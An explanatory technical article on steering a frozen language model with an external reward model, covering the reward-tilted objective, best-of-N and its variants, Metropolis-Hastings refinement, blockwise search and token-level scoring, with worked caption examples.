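# Steering a frozen language model with an external reward model

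## Frozen models, reward models and the goal they share with RLHF

Steering a frozen language model with an external reward model is a way to get better text from the language model without changing its weights. The reward model is a second network that gives a piece of text a single number meant to measure how good it is, and some procedure uses that number to change the output. Researchers also call this inference-time or test-time alignment. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) contrasts it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of turning a raw language model into an assistant, which does update the weights.

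*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) gave the idea its present form. It steered the language model GPT-2 toward chosen topics and sentiments using only word lists and one-layer classifiers, without changing GPT-2's weights. The paper adapted its method from image generation, and a few earlier papers had tried steering a language model with a small neural network.

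### What a language model computes

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and any text generated so far, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. In an example from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025), the text so far is "The color of the sky". The model produces "is", which is added to the text, and then produces "blue" from the longer text. Generation continues until the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit.

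The probability of a whole output y for a prompt x is the product of the probabilities along the way:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

If "is" has probability 0.8 and "blue" then has probability 0.5, the continuation "is blue" has probability 0.4.

At each position, the network's layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. A final linear layer converts the hidden state into one score per vocabulary token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to these probabilities.

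A language model is frozen if its weights stay fixed. It can still behave differently if someone changes its input, alters its hidden state, reweights its token probabilities or discards some of its outputs. Dathathri and colleagues ran gradients backward through GPT-2, but used them to alter its hidden activations for the passage being generated, leaving the weights fixed. Test-time training, a newer practice, does not keep the model frozen, because it updates the weights while the model works on a single problem. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2026), in *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling*, motivate it by a weakness of frozen models, which may need a prohibitive number of attempts if they rarely produce anything like the desired output.

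### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The reward for generated text has to come from data, as Sun and van der Schaar stress. Unlike a game of Go, which ends in a win or a loss, a generated paragraph has no built-in result that can serve as the reward. The data are usually comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent answer.

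Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard procedure. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a human labeller marks the one they prefer. Call the preferred answer y⁺ and the other y⁻. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, assumes that every answer has a hidden score r and that the labeller's choice follows the difference between the scores:

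P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The reward model is a network that estimates r. It is often a copy of a language model with an added linear layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average, over all labelled pairs, of

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The loss falls as the network scores the preferred answer further above the other. If the preferred answer scores one unit higher, the predicted chance of that preference is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With a gap of two units, the chance is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the preferred answer scores one unit lower, the loss is 1.31, and the gradient pushes the two scores toward the correct order.

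The loss depends only on differences between scores. As Rafailov and colleagues prove, adding the same constant to every answer's reward for a given prompt therefore changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy under the RLHF objective. A reward of 3.2 is meaningful only in comparison with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

The reward model can be much smaller than the model it steers. In *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) guided the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with a reward model about a twentieth of its size. In principle, a trained reward model can also guide other language models.

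This training produces a proxy reward, which is fitted to noisy human choices. The true reward, the quality that the proxy should track, is not observed. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two large RLHF projects in which labellers agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time. Hard optimisation can make the proxy and the true reward diverge.

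### CLIP as a ready-made reward

Some scoring models need no preference data because they learned to score for another purpose. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text fits an image. CLIP cannot write captions, so the recurring example below joins it with a text-only language model, which can write them but has no access to the image.

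CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector, and a linear map takes both vectors into a shared space. Radford and colleagues trained the encoders from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. To cover many visual concepts, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query.

Their first attempt trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption, and it learned slowly. They then switched to an easier task, predicting which caption as a whole belongs to which image, and the switch made learning about four times as efficient as predicting the caption's words as an unordered bag. The task works on batches of N pairs:

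1. Encode all N images and all N texts, and scale every vector to length one.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of every image with every text, N × N numbers in all.
3. Multiply the similarities by a learned factor and apply a softmax across the texts for each image, and across the images for each text.
4. Adjust both encoders so that the N true pairs get high probability and the N² − N false ones get low probability.

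The batches held 32,768 pairs, so each one contained more than a billion pairings, of which 32,768 were right.

With only two texts, the softmax in step 3 reduces to σ of the scaled difference between the two cosines. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the text that accompanied the image on the web as the "winner". CLIP is thus a kind of reward model, though it was trained on co-occurrence rather than on people's judgments of which caption is better.

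The CLIP score is the cosine similarity between the vector of an image and the vector of a text. In theory it runs from −1 to 1, but Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, never saw a negative value and generally found values between about 0 and 0.4. To make a metric for captions, they set negative values to zero and multiplied the rest by 2.5, which stretches the usual range to roughly 0 to 1. They also put the words "A photo depicts" before each caption, which helped slightly. The metric reached a rank correlation of 0.51 with a set of 17,000 expert ratings of captions, compared with 0.45 for SPICE and 0.44 for CIDEr, the best-known older metrics. SPICE and CIDEr also need several human-written captions for each image, while CLIP needs none. One consumer graphics card could score about 4,000 image-caption pairs a minute.

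CLIP's cosines fall in a narrow range, so a raw cosine used as a reward must be multiplied by a large number before it has much effect on steering. A difference of 0.1 between two captions is large for CLIP, but exp(0.1) is only 1.11. CLIP's training also multiplied the cosine by a learned factor, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100.

### The objective that steering shares with RLHF

RLHF-style fine-tuning changes the language model's weights to increase the reward its answers receive. Developers first train the pretrained model on examples of good answers, then fit a reward model to comparisons between answers. They then repeatedly generate answers with the language model, score them with the reward model, and update the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Direct preference optimisation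 (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents a reward model plus PPO as the standard pipeline, and also covers DPO and several of its descendants.

The reinforcement-learning stage does not maximise reward alone. Write p for the original model and q for the new distribution over outputs. For each prompt, the aim is to make the following as large as possible:

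J(q) = (average reward under q) − (1/β) × KL(q ‖ p)

The second term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under q of log(q(y | x) / p(y | x)). It is zero when q equals p and grows as q moves away from p. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. β sets the weight of the reward relative to staying close to the original model. Rashid and colleagues write the objective as above, but Rafailov and colleagues put β where 1/β stands here, so a large β in their paper means a small change to the model.

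The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, as Rafailov and colleagues explain. It also prevents the model from collapsing onto a single output, which Korbak and colleagues emphasise. Without the penalty, the best q puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, even if the reward is perfect. Experiments in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation have shown a milder form of this collapse, in which the text becomes repetitive and less fluent. Korbak and colleagues concede that one might want only the best output for tasks such as summarisation. Captioning seems similar, though a system that returns one caption still benefits from a penalty that keeps the caption readable.

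Nothing in J(q) mentions weights. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, start from the same objective for a model that stays frozen, and so do Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*. The objective has an exact solution, which takes a few lines to derive. Put both terms under one average:

J(q) = −(1/β) × average under q of log[ q(y | x) / ( p(y | x) exp(β r(x, y)) ) ]

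The denominator p(y | x) exp(β r(x, y)) is positive but does not sum to one over all outputs. Call its sum Z(x), the normaliser, and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

q⋆(y | x) = p(y | x) exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ p(y | x) exp(β r(x, y))

Substituting q⋆ into J(q) gives

J(q) = (1/β) log Z(x) − (1/β) × KL(q ‖ q⋆)

The first term does not depend on q, and the KL divergence in the second is zero when q = q⋆ and positive otherwise, so q⋆ is the unique optimum. It is the reward-tilted distribution, formed by multiplying each of the frozen model's probabilities by exp(β × reward) and renormalising.

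Korbak and colleagues read this formula as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as evidence. On their account, fine-tuning adjusts the weights to bring the model's distribution close to q⋆, while decoding-time steering is meant to sample from q⋆ without storing it in weights. Their framing also separates failures caused by a wrong reward, which makes q⋆ the wrong target, from failures of the method to reach a correct target.

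### An example with three captions

Suppose a photograph shows two dogs chasing a frisbee, and a frozen text-only model can produce only three captions for it, with CLIP scores of 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35. With the raw scores as the reward and β = 10, the exponents are 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. Subtracting 1.5 from every exponent doesn't change the captions' final probabilities, so this is the same as using rewards of 0, 1 and 2 with β = 1.

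| Caption | Frozen probability | Reward | Probability × exp(reward) | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nice day at the park | 0.6 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.28 |
| A dog on the grass | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.38 |
| Two dogs chase a red frisbee | 0.1 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.34 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | Z = 2.154 | 1.00 |

The average reward rises from 0.5 to 1.06, with a KL divergence of about 0.30 nats. The objective is the difference, 0.77, which equals log Z, as expected from the derivation. The unchanged model would score 0.5. Always returning the frisbee caption would give the full reward of 2 but a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.30 nats, so the objective would be −0.30.

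The best caption is still not the most probable one, because the frozen model assigned it a low probability. Raising β to 3 makes it the most probable. The three probabilities become about 0.01, 0.13 and 0.86, and the divergence rises to 1.69 nats. A fourth caption with probability zero under the frozen model would stay at zero for any β, since the formula only multiplies the frozen model's probabilities.

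### Why real text allows only approximations

Z is a sum of three terms when there are only three captions, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of twenty tokens, and Z has a term for each.

Generating one token at a time still requires the sum. In the example, the frozen model begins with "A" 90% of the time and with "Two" 10% of the time, while the tilted distribution begins with "Two" about 34% of the time. Making that adjustment at the first word requires information about the rewards of the full captions that begin with "Two". In general, the correct probability for a next token is the frozen model's probability multiplied by the average of exp(β × reward) over every possible continuation after that token, then renormalised. Rashid and colleagues note that the number of terms in such sums grows exponentially with the length of the text.

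*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that computing the normaliser exactly is #P-hard even for a very simple goal, that the text should end at exactly a given length. This means the problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. The proof constructs a model that writes out a candidate solution and stops at once if it is correct, so the number of solutions can be calculated from the probability of stopping at that length. This is a worst-case result about a contrived model, and the computation may be easier for ordinary language models. But no efficient method works for every model unless many other hard problems can also be solved efficiently.

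Rejection sampling is an exact method that avoids computing Z. It draws a complete output from the frozen model, keeps it with probability proportional to exp(β × reward), and otherwise discards it and tries again. In the three-caption example, it needs 3.4 draws on average. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the running time scales with the largest ratio of an output's tilted probability to its frozen probability. For a text of n tokens, this ratio can reach 2ⁿ even when no token's probability more than doubles. At 100 tokens, that would be about 10³⁰ draws.

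A value function would help, since it predicts from an unfinished text the reward that the finished text will get. If it gave the exact average of exp(β × reward) for every partial text, sampling from q⋆ would take one pass through the text. But computing exact values is itself intractable in general, so people train approximate ones. Golowich and colleagues prove that if the values may be off by a constant factor, any algorithm that works for every target distribution needs roughly n² queries or more for a text of n tokens, compared with n queries when the values are exact.

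Fine-tuning methods also avoid computing Z(x). DPO compares two answers to the same prompt, so log Z(x) cancels. PPO improves J(q) using samples, which doesn't require Z(x). Both can still only produce distributions that the network's weights can express, and q⋆ may not be one of them.

### Where the reward can enter

Steering methods for frozen models differ mainly in where the reward enters.

A reward model can guide the choice of output after the frozen model has generated several complete texts. Best-of-N, for example, returns the highest-scoring of N samples. The reward model scores only finished text, as it was trained to do.

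The reward can be applied when choosing each next token. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the common form, which adds β times a score for the text so far, including the candidate token, to the candidate's log-probability and then applies the softmax. Normalising is easy because the sum covers one vocabulary and not all continuations. Scoring is the difficult part, because the score must be computed from text that has barely begun.

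The reward model can steer the frozen model through its hidden states. Adding a vector to the network's internal activations shifts the token probabilities. The vector can be fixed in advance or optimised separately for each prompt. Entesari and colleagues optimise it for each prompt and add it just before the last layer. They point out that such vectors can in general only approximate q⋆, because changing the hidden states cannot produce every tilted distribution.

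Finally, the reward can enter through an adapter, a small trained module attached to the frozen model, such as a network that turns an image into input vectors. Training uses the reward to update the adapter's weights but not the language model's, and the system can then run without the reward model.

Dathathri and colleagues combined these routes by using the same small classifier twice, first to push GPT-2's hidden activations toward a topic or sentiment and then to rank several finished samples and keep the best.

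## Choosing among complete outputs

The simplest way to steer a frozen model is to sample several complete outputs from it and use the reward model to pick one. This requires only the finished text and its scores, not the model's weights, hidden states or token probabilities, so it works even with commercial models whose weights are private.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N has three steps:

1. Draw N complete outputs independently from the frozen model.
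2. Score each output with the reward model.
3. Return the output with the highest score.

To caption a photograph, a text-only model could write 16 captions, and CLIP could then pick the one that fits best. The choice depends only on the order of CLIP's scores, so the narrow range of its cosines does not affect it. The number of samples controls the strength of the steering, as β does in the tilted distribution.

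In the three-caption example with N = 4, best-of-N returns "A nice day at the park" only if all four draws produce it, which has probability 0.6⁴, or 0.13. It returns the frisbee caption if at least one draw produces it, which has probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 0.34. It returns "A dog on the grass" with the remaining probability, 0.53. The average reward rises from 0.5 to 1.21, with a KL divergence of 0.52 nats. A tilted distribution with the same average reward would have a divergence of 0.47 nats, so best-of-N is close to the minimum divergence for that reward. With N = 16, the frisbee caption's probability rises to 0.81 and the divergence to 1.62 nats.

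A simple formula limits the divergence for any model and any reward:

KL(best-of-N ‖ p) ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

The limit is 0.64 nats at N = 4, 1.84 at N = 16 and 5.91 at N = 1,000. To derive the formula, suppose that no two outputs tie, and describe each output by its rank u, the fraction of the frozen model's outputs that score no higher. The rank of a single draw is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, while the rank of the best of N draws has density N × uᴺ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-N draws, log N + (N − 1) × (average of log u). The average of log u is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

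The formula is an upper bound on the divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Several earlier papers had treated it as exact. In their counterexample, a model gives one of two outputs with equal probability. Best-of-N can at most make the better output certain, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with N. The formula is accurate when every output is so improbable that the N draws rarely repeat. Long answers usually meet that condition, but short captions may not.

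The divergence from the frozen model grows slowly with N because best-of-N can return only outputs the model has sampled, and drawing N samples makes any given output at most N times as probable. Doubling N doubles the compute but adds at most 0.69 nats to the divergence. Steering by selection therefore stays close to the frozen model's usual text, and it fails when good outputs are too rare to appear among the samples.

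The chance that best-of-N beats a single ordinary sample is also limited. Beirami and colleagues show that, by the reward model's scores, it is at most N/(N + 1), which is 80% at N = 4 and 94% at N = 16. The limit exists because the single sample comes from the same model as the N candidates, so it has a 1 in N + 1 chance of scoring highest.

Theorists have disagreed about whether any selection rule is better than best-of-N. Huang and colleagues earlier judged methods by their average true reward and found best-of-N suboptimal. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judged them by win rate instead, since reward models learn from comparisons and may have no meaningful numerical scale. They prove that best-of-N is optimal by this measure if N is well chosen, under mild conditions on the frozen model and the reward model. They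 also point out that well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better than the more complicated alternative in Huang and colleagues' experiments. The choice of N still matters because quality can decline at large N when the reward is imperfect.

### Soft best-of-N

Best-of-N always takes the top score, however small its lead. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced a gentler version, which draws N outputs as before but then picks one at random:

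P(pick output i) = exp(β × rᵢ) / (exp(β × r₁) + … + exp(β × r_N))

Suppose four draws produce the park caption twice and the dog and frisbee captions once each, with rewards of 0 for park, 1 for dog and 2 for frisbee. With β = 1, the four draws have weights 1, 1, 2.72 and 7.39, so soft best-of-N returns the frisbee caption with probability 0.61, the dog caption with 0.22 and a park caption with 0.17. As β approaches zero, the choice among the draws becomes uniformly random, which is equivalent to sampling from the frozen model. As β grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. Soft best-of-N depends on the scale of the rewards as well as their order, while ordinary best-of-N depends only on their order.

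For a fixed β, the output distribution of soft best-of-N approaches the reward-tilted distribution as N grows. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the soft best-of-N distribution is at most sinh²(β/2)/N. Guaranteeing a divergence below 0.1 nats takes 14 samples at β = 2 but about 55,000 at β = 10. Stronger steering requires more samples because it concentrates the tilted distribution on outputs that the frozen model seldom produces.

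Soft best-of-N has two settings to tune. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposed a version with only one, called Best-of-Poisson. It runs ordinary best-of-N, with N set to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. If the rewards are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence from the frozen model is within 0.007 nats of the minimum possible for the same average reward.

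The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from a distribution whose normaliser is unknown, can also choose among the same N samples. It starts with the first sample as the current output and goes through the rest one at a time. Each new sample replaces the current one if its reward is higher, and otherwise with probability exp(β × (new reward − current reward)). *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) proves that for every N this procedure comes at least as close to the target distribution as choosing by softmax. The proof also implies that the average reward is at least as high.

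Gareev and colleagues introduced the procedure in 2024. It was later studied as a way to combine several fine-tuned models, but the theorem from that work also covers reward-tilted distributions. In toy problems small enough to calculate exactly, nine samples with Metropolis-Hastings came closer to the target than 51 with softmax selection in three of five settings. In one example with long texts, however, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with length. That limit holds for every rule that picks from independent draws, even when both distributions are fully known.

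### Refining one output with Energy-Based Decoding

A way around independent draws is to keep part of a promising output and rewrite the rest. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, built a method called Energy-Based Decoding on this idea. Their interest was in base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. Given a question, a base model may continue it like a web page instead of answering. The method works as follows:

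1. Draw four complete responses from the frozen model and score them.
2. Standardise the scores, by subtracting the mean of the four and dividing by their standard deviation. Take the best response as the current one.
3. Divide the current response into 12 blocks and choose a block boundary at random. Keep the text before it and let the frozen model write a new ending.
4. Score the new response and accept it with probability min(1, exp(β × reward difference)). Otherwise keep the current one.
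5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 twelve times and return the current response.

The acceptance rule contains no probabilities from the language model, even though the target is the reward-tilted distribution. The reason is that the frozen model also writes the proposals. Let a be the prefix that stays, s the current ending and s′ the new one, so that the current response y is a followed by s, and the proposal y′ is a followed by s′. Metropolis-Hastings in general accepts y′ with probability min(1, R), where

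R = [q⋆(y′) × P(propose y from y′)] / [q⋆(y) × P(propose y′ from y)]

Each part can be written out:

- q⋆(y′) = p(a) × p(s′ | a) × exp(β r(y′)) / Z
- q⋆(y) = p(a) × p(s | a) × exp(β r(y)) / Z
- P(propose y′ from y) = P(cut) × p(s′ | a)
- P(propose y from y′) = P(cut) × p(s | a)

After substitution, p(a), p(s | a), p(s′ | a), P(cut) and Z each appear once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they cancel and leave only exp(β × (r(y′) − r(y))). The frozen model already proposes more probable endings more often, so counting their probability again in the acceptance step would be a mistake.

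The three captions give a check with β = 1. Suppose the current caption is "Two dogs chase a red frisbee", with a reward of 2. The cut falls at the beginning, and the frozen model writes "A dog on the grass", with a reward of 1. The algorithm accepts this worse caption with probability exp(−1), or 0.37. Under the tilted distribution, the chance of being at the frisbee caption is 0.34, and the chance of then proposing the grass caption is 0.3, so this move occurs at a rate of 0.34 × 0.3 × 0.37, or 0.038. The algorithm always accepts the reverse move when it is proposed, so that move occurs at a rate of 0.38 × 0.1 × 1, also 0.038. The two rates are equal, so the procedure leaves the tilted distribution unchanged.

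Wang and colleagues used β = 3.5, which makes the rule much stricter. A proposal half a standard deviation worse than the current response is accepted 17% of the time, and one a full standard deviation worse 3% of the time. Their target is also far from the frozen model. If the rewards followed a normal curve, the target's average reward would be 3.5 standard deviations above the frozen model's, at a KL divergence of 6.1 nats. That is more than best-of-1,000 can reach, so a run of twelve steps probably stops well short of the target and mostly searches for higher scores.

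The cancellation also requires a given cut to be equally likely before and after the rewrite. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, had used the same kind of rewriting in QAlign, which cuts at a random token. A given token is more likely to be chosen in a shorter text, so their rule multiplies the exponential by the current length divided by the proposed length. Wang and colleagues omit this factor because they assume the choice of cut doesn't depend on the response. But their algorithm divides the current response into blocks, so the possible cuts may shift when the length changes. If they do, the cancellation is only approximate.

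### What refinement achieved

Wang and colleagues tested five base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on six benchmarks. Three have objectively correct answers: GPQA (graduate-level science), Math500 (mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). The other three are AlpacaEval 2.0 (following instructions), MT-Bench (conversation) and WritingBench (writing). Energy-Based Decoding beat direct decoding, which takes a single ordinary sample, for every model on every benchmark. The table gives the scores on two benchmarks and the average time per question on the objective ones.

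| Base model | Math500, direct → refined | AlpacaEval 2.0, direct → refined | Seconds per objective question, direct → refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.016 → 0.042 | 1.5 → 3.9 | 6.2 → 80.5 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.010 → 0.032 | 2.2 → 7.2 | 8.2 → 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.558 → 0.720 | 8.6 → 21.0 | 9.6 → 93.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.690 → 0.792 | 8.8 → 44.5 | 11.6 → 127.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.366 → 0.704 | 14.6 → 28.2 | 28.2 → 626.0 |

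The gains depend heavily on the frozen model. Qwen3-8B-Base improved fivefold on AlpacaEval, while Llama-3-8B still solved only about 21 of the 500 mathematics problems. The reward improved Llama-3-8B's answer format more than its accuracy. In a separate test of answer format, the share of its responses that contained the required boxed answer rose from 3.2% to 28.5%, while accuracy rose from 1.6% to 4.2%.

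Refinement made Qwen3-8B-Base about 11 times slower on objective questions and 20 times slower on open-ended ones, where the average time was 415 seconds. Wang and colleagues did not use software that batches generation efficiently, so a production system could be considerably faster. The reward model adds little overhead. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.720 on Math500 with a 0.6-billion-parameter reward model and 0.722 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

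Wang and colleagues also compared the refined base models with their post-trained versions, which have had instruction training. They report that refinement closed a substantial part of the gap and sometimes matched or exceeded the post-trained model. They then checked whether the two kinds of model got the same questions right. Across five pairs of models and 1,000 questions, the average correlation rose from 0.256 with direct decoding to 0.385 with refinement, which is still modest. Some of the increase may come from higher accuracy alone, because models with very different accuracies cannot have highly correlated patterns of right and wrong answers.

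### The missing comparison with best-of-N

Wang and colleagues call best-of-N a particularly relevant baseline but do not test it. They compare Energy-Based Decoding only with direct decoding and Power Sampling, which samples from a sharpened version of the model's own distribution and uses no reward. With Qwen3-8B-Base, Power Sampling scored 29.2 on AlpacaEval, compared with 8.8 for direct decoding and 44.5 for Energy-Based Decoding, and it tied with Energy-Based Decoding on Math500. It did much worse on open-ended tasks with the other models, and it was slower throughout.

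Energy-Based Decoding generates four full responses and twelve new endings, with sixteen reward scores. If an ending is on average about half a response long, the total text is equivalent to about ten full responses. A fair baseline would be best-of-10, to match the amount of text, or best-of-16, to match the number of scores, with the same reward model. Without this comparison, the results show that a small reward model can greatly improve a frozen model's answers, but not that rewriting endings works better than drawing more samples.

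Some details in the paper suggest that plain selection could account for much of the gain. When Wang and colleagues varied the settings on a validation set, the best accuracy, 0.814, came from enlarging the initial pool to 25 responses, the largest size they tried. The best values of β and the number of steps each gave 0.792. In one case study, Qwen3-8B-Base answered a chemistry question correctly after the algorithm had rejected every rewrite. The answer came from the initial pool, so the method was equivalent to best-of-4 in that case.

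Faria and Smith compared QAlign with best-of-N, using 1,024 samples per question from an 8-billion-parameter model. QAlign averaged 67.1% over five benchmarks and best-of-N averaged 53.5%, but the comparison favours QAlign in two ways. QAlign picks its final answer by a vote among all the responses it visited, and voting among ordinary samples without any reward already averaged 62.3%. The sample size is also large enough for best-of-N to suffer from errors in the reward. On grade-school mathematics with a specially trained reward model, best-of-N outperformed QAlign at some intermediate budgets. Refinement may therefore have its clearest advantage at budgets far larger than those Wang and colleagues used.

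Later work applies refinement to models that take images as input. *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models at Test Time* (2026) rewrites responses block by block with Metropolis-Hastings, using retrieved examples to guide the rewriting and reduce the computation needed for long outputs.

### Dropping weak candidates and searching by block

Best-of-N uses as much compute on a poor candidate as on a good one. Speculative rejection reduces this waste by scoring candidates before they are complete and abandoning the weakest. Block-by-block search draws several versions of the first block of text, keeps the best, draws several continuations of it, and repeats this until the output is complete.

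Selecting each part of an output separately can earn a higher reward than selecting among complete outputs. Suppose an output has twelve independent parts, each worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the reward is their average. The best of four complete outputs scores about 0.65 on average, because good and bad parts mostly cancel out within each output. Choosing the best of four versions of each part scores about 0.94, although both methods generate 48 parts. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* uses a similar model to explain why selecting whole sequences becomes inefficient as they get longer. Selecting by part has a smaller advantage in real text, where early words constrain later ones.

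This dependence on early words is also a reason to search hardest at the start. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) found that the variance of the reward among candidate blocks fell by more than 75% between the first block and the fourth. Their method, AdaSearch, therefore draws more of its samples early. For a four-block response, it might draw 6, 3, 2 and 1 candidates instead of 3 for each block.

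Quamar and colleagues compared AdaSearch with best-of-30 on eight models and four datasets, letting each method sample the same amount of text. They measured how often each method's response beat the unsteered model's, and AdaSearch had the higher win rate in 31 of the 32 comparisons. For example, with Mistral-7B on grade-school mathematics, AdaSearch beat the unsteered model 77% of the time and best-of-30 beat it 54% of the time. Block searches such as AdaSearch also make more calls to the reward model, but these add little compute if that model is small.

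Keeping only one block at a time makes a poor early choice permanent. AdaBeam, from the same paper, keeps several unfinished responses, extends each one and then drops the lowest-scoring ones. On a test of harmlessness with four models, starting with many candidates and narrowing them down raised the win rate by 2 to 5 percentage points compared with keeping the number constant. Energy-Based Decoding can repair an early mistake because it may later cut the response at a point before the mistake.

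Taking the highest-scoring block is not always best either. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which methods designed to maximise reward earn less of it than methods designed to sample from the tilted distribution. The best choice also depends on how many samples are left. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) values an unfinished answer by the expected best result of N more samples, instead of the average result. Suppose one opening always leads to a reward of 0.6, and another leads to a reward of 1 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. The first is better for a single sample, but with ten samples the second has an expected best reward of 0.89. All these searches need scores for unfinished text, which ordinary reward models have not learned to give.

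## Scoring each next token

Token-level steering needs a score for every candidate token at every position, while block-by-block search needs one for the unfinished text only every few dozen tokens. The extra scoring lets token-level steering apply the reward to each word, and it generates only one text, compared with N for best-of-N. Most research on token-level steering concerns the scorer.

### The token-level rule

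Each candidate token v for position i gets the score

score(v) = log p(v | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) + β × r(x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁ v)

The reward term scores the text so far with v added to the end. Each step works as follows:

1. Run the frozen model and keep its k most probable next tokens, often ten.
2. Add each of these tokens to the text so far, and score the k resulting fragments with the reward model.
3. Compute score(v) for each candidate.
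4. Take the candidate with the highest score, or apply the softmax to the scores and sample.

Suppose a caption for the frisbee photograph so far reads "Two dogs chase a", with k = 3, β = 20 and CLIP as the reward model. β has to be large because CLIP's cosine similarities differ only slightly.

| Candidate | Frozen probability | CLIP score of the fragment | log p + 20 × CLIP score | Steered probability |
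|---|---|---|---|---|
| ball | 0.6 | 0.27 | 4.89 | 0.54 |
| cat | 0.3 | 0.22 | 3.20 | 0.10 |
| frisbee | 0.1 | 0.34 | 4.50 | 0.36 |

The reward more than triples the probability of "frisbee", but a system that always picks the highest-scoring word would still write "ball". At β = 30, "frisbee" becomes the most probable word, with probability 0.55. MAGIC, a captioning method from 2022, uses CLIP scores in a similar way.

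Keeping only k candidates limits the number of calls to the reward model, but it prevents the reward from promoting a token outside the frozen model's top k. The steering strength, β, also needs tuning. When Rashid and colleagues varied β on a summarisation task with k = 10, the average reward was −0.02 at β = 0.5, 3.88 at both 1.5 and 2, and 2.65 at 2.5.

### The exact score for a fragment

The rule samples from the reward-tilted distribution only if it scores fragments in one particular way. Let t be a fragment, and let A(t) be the average of exp(β × final reward) over the frozen model's continuations of t. The exact score is

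V(t) = (1/β) × log A(t)

*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives this known result and builds a steering method on it. Putting V(t) into the rule multiplies each candidate's probability by A(t), the correction that the tilted distribution requires. In the example with three complete captions and β = 1, A is 1.57 for captions beginning with "A" and 7.39 for the one beginning with "Two". These values produce the 34% chance of "Two" given earlier.

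V(t) is close to the plain average of the final reward when β is close to zero, and approaches the highest reward of any possible continuation as β becomes very large. Several steering methods use one of these two extremes at every β, so they can choose the wrong token.

Zhou and colleagues give an example with two branches. The safe branch always leads to a reward of 0.1. The risky branch leads to a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and to 0 otherwise, so its plain average is 0.05. Suppose the frozen model takes each branch half the time. At β = 10, the exact score of the risky branch is 0.70, and exact steering takes it 99.8% of the time. Steering by the plain average takes it 38% of the time, and this share falls toward zero as β grows. The plain average is too low because it leaves out the steering of later tokens, which almost always leads to the reward of 1 once the risky branch is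 taken. When β is below about 1.4, steering is weak enough that the safe branch is the better choice.

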